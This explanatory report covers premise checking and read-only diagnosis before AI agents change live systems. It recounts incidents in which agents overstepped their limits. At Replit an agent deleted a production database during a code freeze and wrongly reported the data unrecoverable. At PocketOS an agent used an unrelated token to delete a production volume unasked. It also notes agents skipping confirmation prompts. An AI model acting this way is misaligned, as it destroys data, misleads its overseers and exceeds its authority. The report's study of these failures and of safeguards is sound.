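# Premise checking and read-only diagnosis before automated changes to live systems

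## What does it mean to check a premise before changing a live system?

A *live system*, also called production, is the running system that real users and data depend on, such as a shop's payment service or a hospital's booking database. Most organisations also keep a *staging system*, a copy with test data where engineers try changes first. The two can look almost the same to someone typing commands, and a command run with the wrong password or address reaches the wrong system.

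Until recently, people typed the commands that changed live systems. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering, the trade of keeping large online services running, describes how companies have employed systems administrators to assemble software into a service and then respond to events and updates as they occur. AI agents now do part of this work. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next action. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of the loop for coding agents: the model generates an action, the environment executes it, and the harness returns an observation.

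The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, runs its actions and sets its permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) repeats an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code, the company's coding tool, is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. For live systems, the permissions matter most. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists a permission model among the components of any harness. This is a set of rules for which actions run automatically, which need approval and which the agent may not take.

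### Reading, writing and undoing

A *read* leaves the system's state unchanged, such as listing the disk volumes in a cloud account. A *write* is any action that changes that state, such as deleting a volume. A *dry run* shows what a write would do without applying it.

It can be hard to tell whether an operation only reads from a system or also changes it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool carry four yes-or-no hints: whether it modifies its environment, whether a modification destroys something, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with external parties. These hints can be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that a database query beginning with SELECT, the standard verb for reading, is not necessarily read-only, because its effects also depend on the functions inside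 it and the server's behaviour.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a system exactly after a write: the prior state was recorded in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first requirement. For example, if an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, deleting its own copy of the message does not undo the disclosure.

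Other people may keep working after an agent changes a file, so a rollback can erase their work. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited a separate paragraph, and a rollback then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This returned the file to its original bytes but erased the later edit in all four variants of the file. A merge that compared both versions with the saved original removed only the agent's edit. Where both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. Four small text files are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but any restore that ignores later writes will overwrite them. *POLAR* (2026) gives a looser standard from classical planning theory, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the initial state. The rollback in the experiment meets that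 standard even though it erased another person's edit.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what recovery would take:

| Class | What recovery takes |
|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since no outside state changed |
| Restorable | A saved copy that the agent itself can write back, with no outsider having seen the change |
| Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost |
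| Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, as with disclosure or the destruction of the only copy |

An action's class depends on the circumstances. Deleting a volume may be restorable if last night's snapshot exists and nobody has written to the volume since, but beyond remedy once that snapshot has expired. In this report, an *irreversible change* is a write whose effects nobody can fully undo with the means at hand. This includes every row of the table from "compensable" down.

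*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's context and its effects on the world. The harness can always roll back the context (the agent's working text, including its conclusions so far) by truncating it, but can only partly undo what the agent has done to the world. A mistaken belief therefore wastes some tokens and time while it stays in the context, and does more damage once the agent makes the first write that depends on it.

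### A valid argument for the wrong deletion

Suppose a team asks an agent to reduce its storage costs, and the agent reasons as follows:

> This volume is unused.
> Team policy allows the deletion of unused volumes.
> So delete this volume.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. The argument about the volume is valid. But if the accounts department needs the volume at the end of each quarter, at least one premise is false, so the argument is unsound and the deletion destroys the accounts.

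A *premise* is a statement about the system or the task that a recommendation assumes to be true. A *step* is one inference or action in the agent's reasoning or plan, and it can be correct even when a premise is false. A reviewer who checks the plan step by step will find that the policy exists, that it covers unused volumes, and that the command names the right volume, so every step passes.

The agent most likely arrived at the false premise that the volume was unused by listing the account's volumes and finding that this one wasn't attached to any machine. That inference depends on another, unstated premise, that nobody needs an unattached volume. Running the same listing again would only confirm that the volume is unattached. To check whether it is unused, the agent has to look at the date of the last write, the schedule of quarterly jobs or the owner's label, or ask the owner.

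Few premises need that much checking. If the agent believes the volume is 500 gigabytes and it is actually 400, the error doesn't change whether deleting it is right. An *essential premise* is one whose falsity would change which action is right, and the premise that the volume is unused is clearly essential here.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. If the volume really is unused, deleting it does no harm, even though the agent was no more careful than it would have been if the deletion had destroyed the accounts. A run of clean outcomes is therefore rather weak evidence that anyone is checking premises.

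### Where preconditions come from

A *precondition* is a condition that must hold at the moment of a write for the write to be correct. The idea is more than half a century older than today's agents. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed a way to prove what a program does, and with it a notation:

P {Q} R

The formula means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. For the volume, P is "nobody needs the data on this volume", Q is the delete command, and R is "the volume is gone and nobody has lost data they need". If P is false, the formula guarantees nothing about the result.

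Hoare's rule for joining programs applies to long plans. If the first part is certain to produce exactly the condition that the second part requires, then running the two in sequence achieves the final result, provided that the first part's precondition holds. An engineer can extend the plan to twenty parts and prove that each produces the condition the next requires, but the result still depends on the first part's precondition, which those proofs can't establish.

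Hoare added two cautions that carry over to live systems. First, the notation covers only programs that finish, so a deletion script that hangs halfway falls outside the guarantee. Second, some programs rely on a peculiarity of one machine. Hoare wrote that programmers should state that reliance among the "preconditions of successful use", so that whoever moves the program to another machine knows what to check. The same caution applies when a command that worked in staging is run in production.

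Planning research in robotics arrived at the same idea. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described STRIPS, a planning program for a robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. They defined each action by its precondition and its effects. For example, the robot can push an object from one place to another only if both are at the starting place. Afterwards, the program replaces their old positions in its records with the new ones. Before STRIPS could use an action in a plan, it had to prove that the precondition followed from its *world model*, a set of logical statements about the rooms and boxes.

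STRIPS proved that an action's preconditions held using its model of the world, but the robot had to move in the actual room. Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled that the robot often reached a different state from the one the planner expected, because of faults in the world model, the robot's moving parts, or both. STRIPS also assumed that nothing changed except through its own planned actions. That assumption doesn't hold for a live system, where colleagues and scheduled jobs write all day, so a precondition that held during planning may need to be tested again at the moment of writing.

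The group built a monitor to supervise the robot as it carried out a plan, because the actual room could differ from the one the plan expected. At every step, according to *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), the monitor checked, among other things, whether the next portion of the plan could run in the current state of the world. An exact match with the expected room was neither likely nor necessary, since most facts about a room don't affect whether a plan succeeds. The monitor worked out a "kernel", the set of statements that had to be true for the remaining actions to succeed, and tested only those. This is close to the idea of an essential premise. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged in their retrospective that the monitor made no allowance for a faulty sensor. It also did not collect more data when it could not determine whether a statement was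 true. For an agent on a live system, checking a premise consists mostly of collecting more data.

Researchers have since applied this work to language models. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a Hoare-style contract to each tool a model can call. StateMirror, built by Shan and colleagues, extracts the unstated conditions that a coding agent's proposed action depends on (that a file exists, that a module will import) and tests each with a read-only check before the action runs. Such checks catch calls that cannot work as intended. Deleting the accounts volume, however, would produce no error message, so the relevant condition there concerns correctness and is harder to extract from the text of a command.

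Human operators learned a similar lesson from experience. l2dy's *Change Management*, a set of personal notes on running online services, attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes to a live system. The figure is a rule of thumb, but it explains why operations teams follow so much procedure when making changes. The notes list gradual rollout, fast detection of problems, safe rollback and mandatory review. Gradual rollout and rollback suit changes that a team can make in stages and undo. Deleting a volume that has no backup allows neither, so the team has to catch any mistake in the review beforehand, and a review that covers only the steps would have approved the deletion. Real incidents seem to fit this pattern. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points to three high-profile failures in which an agent proceeded even though a precondition did not hold.

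### Two proposals

One remedy is to audit the premises of a recommendation as well as its steps. Before anyone approves a write, a person or a program lists what the recommendation assumes, picks out the essential premises and tests them against the system. If a premise fails its test or can't be tested, the right response may be *abstention*, which means deliberately not acting and either saying why or asking for what is missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a version in which the agent blocks its own next tool call and names the unmet condition. It then asks the user a specific question, makes one limited check, or hands the matter to a human with an account of what it tried.

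The other proposal, which concerns faults, is to finish a read-only diagnosis before making any irreversible change. *Read-only diagnosis* means finding the cause of a fault using only operations that leave the system's state unchanged. The aim is usually to find the *root cause*, the originating fault behind the observed symptoms. A *mitigation* is an action that reduces the harm of a fault, whether or not anyone knows the root cause. During the diagnosis, the team can still use mitigations that it can fully undo, such as sending traffic to a spare server.

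These proposals are often made together, but an agent can follow one without the other. Suppose a service stops because its cloud account has reached a storage quota. An agent reads the logs and correctly identifies the quota as the root cause without changing anything. It then deletes an "unused" volume to make room. The agent has followed the diagnosis rule but still loses the accounts, because the false premise that the volume was unused concerned the remedy, and the diagnosis did not test it. In the original cost-cutting task there was no fault to diagnose, so only checking the premises could have helped.

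The two practices also have different drawbacks. An audit takes some effort on every recommendation, including the many that were already fine. The diagnosis rule is no burden on a quiet day, but it can do serious harm during an outage, because users have no service while the reading is done. A team could sensibly audit premises everywhere and still suspend the diagnosis rule when waiting would do more damage than a wrong change.

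## What went wrong when agents changed live systems on a false premise?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI agents deleted live databases in at least four incidents that the affected customers made public. Each time, the command worked as designed, but the agent was wrong about what it would affect. People made this error long before agents did. In 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, published a detailed post-mortem of one such deletion, which is a useful baseline.

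### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab kept its database on a primary server, db1, with a standby copy on db2. On the evening of 31 January, a surge in load stopped the copying between them, and engineers tried to rebuild the standby. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how they emptied the database directory on db2 and ran pg_basebackup, a program that copies the database from db1. The program hung without printing anything useful. They changed two settings and traced what it was waiting for, but it kept hanging.

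One engineer then guessed that the earlier attempts had left files behind on the standby, and deleted the directory again from a terminal that was connected to db1 instead of the standby. The engineer stopped the command within seconds of noticing, but only about 4.5 GB of 300 GB remained, according to the company's first notes, which InfoQ (2017) reprinted.

The guess about leftover files was wrong too, since pg_basebackup normally waits in silence until the primary starts sending data. On db2 that mistake would have been harmless, because the engineers had already emptied the directory there. The deletion was destructive because of the mistaken belief about the host, which the `hostname` command would have exposed by printing the current machine's name.

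GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost about six hours of database changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It would have lost nearly 24 hours of changes if an engineer hadn't happened to take a snapshot that afternoon for a load test. Afterwards, GitLab planned hourly snapshots, automated backup tests and command prompts that make each host easier to recognise. It chose not to focus on blocking dangerous commands because a safer delete command doesn't prevent disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

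### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and hosts web applications. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, had been building an app with it for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes Fast Company's interview with Replit's chief executive. A code freeze (a ban on changes) was in force.

Gizmodo reports that the agent later admitted it had "panicked" after detecting what looked like an empty database. It ran an unauthorised command that deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. If the agent's statement is accurate, the false premise was that the database was empty. The agent could have tested this by confirming which database it was connected to and then counting the rows in a few tables.

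Another false premise was that the database could not be restored. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible and said all versions of the database were destroyed. He then found that the rollback worked, but a customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. The Stack reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, also said that backups existed and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. In its own account, SaaStr attributes the wrong answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. Reading that documentation, or listing the available restore points, would have corrected the error.

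Masad called the deletion unacceptable. In statements that NDTV quotes, he offered a refund, promised a post-mortem and announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote under the name alexeyondata, is the fullest account.

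Both sites shared one Terraform setup. Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description, and it records what it manages in a *state file*. Claude had advised keeping the sites separate, but Grigorev wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the run, and asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and so could remove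 them more cleanly.

This looked logical to Grigorev, who let it run. The argument was sound only if the state file listed only the duplicates, but by then it listed the whole course platform. The command removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the automated snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev's console didn't show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Either `terraform state list`, which prints what the state file covers, or a dry run of the destroy command would have shown the production database among the targets.

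The deletion happened because the missing state file came back. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates. The lesson "don't lose the state file" therefore leaves out the false premise that led to the deletion.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells booking software, mainly to car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI coding tool, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

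The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, identifying it only by its ID. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held the production database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Looking up the ID to see which environment and services used the volume should have shown that this guess was wrong.

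Railway's documentation also contained a warning that the call permanently deletes the volume and all its data. A Railway employee quoted it in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, in reply to another customer who had asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April. Reading the warning would have shown the PocketOS agent that it could not undo a wrong guess, though not which environment the call would affect.

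Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. Crane spent the next day, a Saturday, helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. Crane published the story after about 30 hours, when Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The article also notes that no statement from Cursor or Anthropic had appeared.

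### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database, July 2026

In late July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, had wiped a personal website's database within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) and Antipov's longer Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), both retell the developer's story, so the details here are second-hand.

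The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. The agent had a direct connection to the live database and permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. It used Prisma, a toolkit for managing that structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay the project's past changes in a scratch copy called a *shadow database*. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma empties this copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a comparison command, and gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

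Prisma wiped all 22 tables. The deleted data included nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's users and reviews. The agent then stopped and reported what it had done. Backups saved part of the data, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest.

Antipov writes in the headline that the agent confused the live database with a test one, but the command is equally consistent with the agent knowing that the address was the live one and believing that a command called "diff" only reads. Comparing the address with the live site's would have caught the first mistake, and reading the documentation on shadow databases would have caught the second. An auditor who checked only the address might have confirmed that it was correct and allowed the command to run.

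People also make this mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway customer, azarapersi, described running the same command with the same wrong address on a live business's database. The customer had no backups, and Railway replied automatically that it could not restore the data.

Prisma removed the hazard. Madden writes that Prisma 8 has no shadow database and plans a change by comparing two versions of the written schema. Madden calls such losses "tool failures" more than agent failures. That view helps Prisma promote its new version, but the customer's mistake supports it.

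### What permissions, confirmations and backups explain

A false premise explains why an agent or engineer chose the wrong command, but not why the command had access to live data, why nothing stopped it, or why the data was hard to recover.

| Incident | Why the write could reach live data | Why nothing stopped it | What happened to the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | The engineer had rights on both servers | The prompts did not clearly distinguish the hosts | The main backups had failed unnoticed, but a snapshot six hours old survived |
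| Replit | An agent in development could write to the production database | Nothing enforced the code freeze | Rollback worked, although the agent had ruled it out |
| DataTalks.Club | The agent could run Terraform on the shared setup | An auto-approve setting skipped the confirmation | The snapshots went with the database, but AWS still had one |
| PocketOS | A token meant for managing web domains covered the whole account | The API deleted at once | The volume's own backups disappeared with it, but Railway recovered the data |
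| Opus 5 report | The developer gave the agent access to the live database | Prisma empties a shadow database without asking | Partial backups existed |

Changing almost any condition in the table's two middle columns would have prevented the loss, even if the agent had still acted on the false premise. For example, if the agent at PocketOS had made the same bad guess with a token limited to staging, its request would have failed. A later section, on keeping agents read-only until someone approves a change, explains how to restrict credentials this way.

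Crane and Railway disagree about how much Railway was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token carried the widest access available. Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, so that one made for web domains could never delete a volume. According to Abdelwahab, workspace and project tokens limit where they can be used. Only third-party apps, which log in by another route, get permissions for particular actions.

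Crane posted the story as jeremyccrane on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, under the title *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. One commenter objected to Crane's complaint about the missing confirmation, asking where anyone would type "DELETE" in a request between two programs. Another pointed to AWS's deletion protection, a setting that a separate request must switch off before the deletion can go ahead. Railway chose a delay instead, announcing in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted through its API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its dashboard already did.

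A delay probably protects better than a confirmation prompt, because it still works when everybody shares the false premise. Grigorev watched the agent propose `terraform destroy`, found the reasoning sensible and would presumably have confirmed it. Agents can also bypass prompts on their own. Madden points out that some tools' error messages include the option that skips the warning, and links this to a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 tables deleted. The settings file in that case pointed at production, and the tool did not check for this.

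People, rather than agents, held many of the most damaging false beliefs about backups. GitLab's nightly backup had been failing because the backup program was a different version from the database. The warning emails never arrived because the receiving mail server rejected them, and nobody was responsible for testing a restore. Grigorev had assumed that the automated snapshots would outlive the database, and Crane had not realised that deleting a volume also deleted the backups stored with it. A trial restore into a separate database would have exposed GitLab's missing backups in advance, but it would probably have succeeded for Grigorev and Crane, whose backups existed until the deletion removed them too. They needed to check whether the backups would survive the loss of the original, and Railway had documented that a volume's backups would not. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's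 control and runs a nightly trial restore that counts the rows in a table to confirm that the copy is usable.

The agents at Replit and PocketOS also acted without authority, since nobody had asked either one to delete anything. They would have exceeded their instructions even if the database had been empty or the volume had belonged to staging, though probably nobody outside the two companies would have heard about it.

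### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, taken a destructive action that nobody had requested, and not read Railway's documentation. Crane treats this reply as an on-the-record statement by the agent.

But a language model composes such a reply afterwards, from whatever the session still contains. That may include the commands, their results, some earlier reasoning text and the user's accusation. An explanation that fits this material will sound convincing whether or not it describes what led to the deletion.

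Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether a model can explain its own past actions. One argued that it can only construct reasons afterward, from the context it recorded. Others replied that this context includes any reasoning the model wrote before acting, so the model can consult it. This drew the objection that such text doesn't reliably reflect how the model reached its output. One commenter cited Anthropic's introspection experiments as evidence that models have some access to their own states. Several observed that people also invent reasons for what they have done. This is forum debate, not research, and the comparison with people is mainly a reason to be careful with human explanations too.

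The session log could be used to check only part of the PocketOS agent's confession. It would show whether the agent opened the documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it, but not whether the agent "guessed" that the deletion would stay within staging, unless the agent had written that down beforehand. Crane's account offers no evidence of this false premise besides the confession. The agent may never have considered the deletion's scope and may have produced a belief about it only when asked. Looking up the volume would have prevented the deletion either way, but researchers would learn little from the confession about why agents skip such checks.

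The Replit case gives a more direct reason to doubt an agent's account of its own motives. The agent that attributed its deletion to panic also reported that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent, when prompted to score its own behaviour, produced a 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. A model that produces such a score on request will also produce a motive when asked for one.

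### Who reports these incidents

Most of these accounts come from the person who lost the data. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time the post appeared and wrote it before the data was recovered, so anyone who read only that post would believe that three months of bookings were permanently lost. Railway and Prisma each recommended their own products in their replies. Grigorev's account is easier to trust because Grigorev accepts the blame, and did so again in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. GitLab's account is the strongest of the five, with a timeline, a causal analysis and notes from the night of the incident.

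Even if all five accounts were completely accurate, they couldn't show how often agents act on unchecked premises. Nobody knows how many times agents ran similar commands on live systems in the same period, and people whose agents guessed correctly had no reason to write about it, or even to notice. The developer in the Opus 5 case complained that older models had "never wiped my database", but that compares one deletion with an unknown number of sessions on easier or luckier tasks, so it can't show that the newer model is more dangerous. Measuring the rate requires experiments that also count the runs where nothing went wrong.

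## How often do agents fail because they never checked a premise?

Nobody has measured how often this happens on live systems. The available figures come from experiments in *sandboxes*, isolated environments where an agent can do no lasting harm. In a study of command-line agents, 31 percent of the failed runs started with a false premise, the most common cause. Later sections cover the narrower failures of needlessly editing code that somebody has already fixed and misdiagnosing cloud faults.

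### The largest single cause

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a terminal, as engineers do to administer many servers. The 89 tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a public collection in which a run passes only if the machine's final state satisfies a set of tests. The researchers combined three harnesses with seven models. Three models were closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them (Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Of the 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed.

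For each failed run, they identified the *decisive error*, the one that determined the failure, and assigned it a cause. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read the whole run and decided the final labels.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise: the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | 24.0% |
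| Neglect of a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Reasonable plan, faulty execution | 8.8% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal: the agent carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Premature action: the agent skipped basic verification | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

False premises and premature actions together account for 34.4 percent of failures, which is probably the fairest estimate of how many come from not checking. Zhao and colleagues also report 57.9 percent for all "epistemic" errors, in which the agent had access to the information it needed but misused it. That higher figure includes forgotten requirements and misread output, which aren't missing checks. Across all 1,794 runs, including the successful ones, about one in five failed because of a false premise.

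In one of these runs, the agent, a Gemini model, had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error `sudo: not found`. This error means only that the machine doesn't have that program, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else.

`/srv/shared` must already have existed when the agent decided that it couldn't create it. At the second step, the agent had joined two commands with `&&`, which runs the second only if the first succeeds. The first command created the folder without `sudo`, and the error came from the second. Listing the contents of `/srv` would have shown that the folder was there.

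### How long the error stays hidden

Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, where a step is one turn of the agent's loop. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

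These medians overstate how long the chance to recover lasted. The median gap within a run between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, and 39 percent of runs had no gap. "No return" means only that the agent never recovered; nobody tested whether it could have.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository (a folder whose changes the program Git tracks). At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`. The `cd` failed without printing anything, and because a successful `cd` normally prints nothing either, the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote the site's pages there for the next 16 steps without an error. At step 23 it tried to record its work, and Git's output showed that the folder was not a repository. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, at step 3 would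 have shown that the agent had not moved.

The pages themselves may have been good. A reviewer who looked only at what the agent was writing would have had nothing to object to until step 23. On a live system, the first harmful write could have happened long before then.

An automated monitor did not do much better. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of each run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. It caught at most 28.8 percent of the runs that could no longer recover. For runs that began with a false premise, it caught 15 percent when given only the task's name and 32 percent when also given the task's main requirements. The human annotators had the advantage of knowing how each run ended when they located the decisive error, and some of the assumptions they marked may have looked reasonable at the time.

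Most agents kept working after the point of no return. In 24 percent of failed runs, the agent noticed something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause, then spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing. These runs accounted for 39 percent of all wasted steps, with a median of 21 further steps each. In a sandbox this wastes only time and computing power, but on a live system many of those repairs would be further writes based on the same wrong diagnosis.

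Errors were also common in successful runs, 71 percent of which recovered from at least one. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 percent), but the agent responded to at least one signal in time in 92 percent of the successful runs and only 37 percent of the failed ones. This comparison can't show that responding caused the success, because the easier tasks may also have had clearer error messages.

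### Does correcting the belief repair the work?

When readers label a failed run "false premise", they are judging why it failed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, came closer to testing whether false beliefs cause failures by correcting agents' false beliefs and checking whether their work improved. They ran four open-weight models on 100 realistic programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. These models expose their *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts.

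A language model went through 400 runs and extracted 76,537 checkable claims, such as what a function returns or what the task requires. An agent then compared each claim with the original code and documentation, and at least 9.6 percent were false. The models were wrong about the existing code more often than about the requirements (13.5 versus 5.5 percent). They rarely invented things. Most of the false claims that people confirmed named a real function or file but misstated its behaviour or scope, so checking only that it exists would have missed them.

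The 400 runs produced 188 incorrect patches (sets of code changes). The researchers worked out a repair for each one, then searched the agent's reasoning for false claims connected to the defects. They found at least one such claim in 127 of the 188 cases, or 67.6 percent.

In one case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags in a web forum for privileged users. While reasoning about whether the reserved tags should be case-sensitive, it wrote, "Probably exact." But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. Reading the code that stores tags would have shown this. The task's tests did not cover this defect.

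The researchers then replayed each failed run until just before submission, sent the agent a message correcting one false claim, and asked it to revise its patch.

| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| One claim at a time, 182 replays | The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 (89.0%) |
| The same 182 replays | The revised patch passed all the task's tests in 21 (11.5%) |
| All the linked claims in a run at once | 22 of the 188 failed runs (11.7%) then passed |

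The gap between 89.0 and 11.5 percent arose mainly because many patches had other defects and some tests never exercised the behaviour that the agent had just fixed. In the 127 runs with a linked claim, repairs tied to those claims made up on average only 40 percent of the lines that needed changing. Most of the wrong patches therefore involved false beliefs, but correcting those beliefs was seldom enough to complete the task.

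Wang and colleagues conclude that the claims caused the defects. The replays support this, but less firmly than the 89 percent figure implies. A message correcting a claim about tag names also hints at where to look, and a competent agent might have found the defect from that hint alone. A comparison group that received the hint without the correction would have separated the two effects. The researchers also didn't examine why the models made these claims, so some may come from misreading the code rather than not reading it.

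Only about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs was directly linked to a defect. Such claims are close to false essential premises. False claims also appeared in 96.7 percent of the successful runs, so an auditor who reported every false statement in an agent's reasoning would mostly report harmless ones.

### Acting without reading

Some agents never open the files that would correct them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents given small jobs in real software projects. The most common was this failure to read files, labelled "File Read". It occurred at a rate of 22 to 33 percent when agents wrote code, up to 67.5 percent when they moved or deleted files, and up to 98.5 percent when they had to run or test existing code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 23.0, 18.5 and 73.5 percent, respectively, on these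 three groups of tasks.

The measure flags a run if the agent skipped a required file or opened a file outside the required list. On a live system, opening extra files may simply be caution. The published figures are therefore upper limits on how often agents acted without reading what they needed.

The figures for writing code are averages over three kinds of task, two of which needed only the file at hand. In two of the harnesses, smolagents and OpenHands, no run on those two kinds was at fault. On the third kind, which also needed other files, the rate was between 65 and 100 percent. Live systems are more like the third kind, because the evidence against a premise is often outside the place where the agent is working.

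In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to move a function to another file without breaking the code that used it. It started editing after reading only two of the five relevant files, skipping a test file and two modules.

Reading the right files doesn't guarantee the right action. In one group of 50 tasks, the agent had to find and delete a file that didn't belong in a folder. GPT-5 in the smolagents harness broke the reading rule in only 2 percent of these runs, but in 92 percent it deleted at least one file it should have kept. Do and colleagues attribute such mistakes to agents not analysing a file's imports, the lines that name the other code it depends on. The agent had opened the files but hadn't used their contents to check whether a file was out of place before deleting it.

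Telling agents to read first helped only a little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, written rules that included an instruction to inspect relevant files cut the "File Read" rate from 52 to 39 percent in smolagents and from 60 to 56 percent in OpenHands, but agents given these rules failed more tasks in both harnesses. Combining selected rules with purpose-built tools, including one that lists a file's dependencies, lowered the rate to 21 percent in smolagents and 44 percent in OpenHands.

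### Acting first and objecting afterwards

An agent that checks its premises must also stop when one of them fails. Whether it does is hard to measure fairly, because an agent that refused everything would look very careful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *AGENTABSTAIN* by building tasks in pairs. The agent should act in one version of each task, while the other version has a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools, so the agent should refuse or ask. In one of these changed versions, the user calls a document the approved 2024 draft, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

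An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right. Each pair has one version where the agent should act and one where it should abstain, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that guesses, acting with probability *p* regardless of the task, gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 percent.

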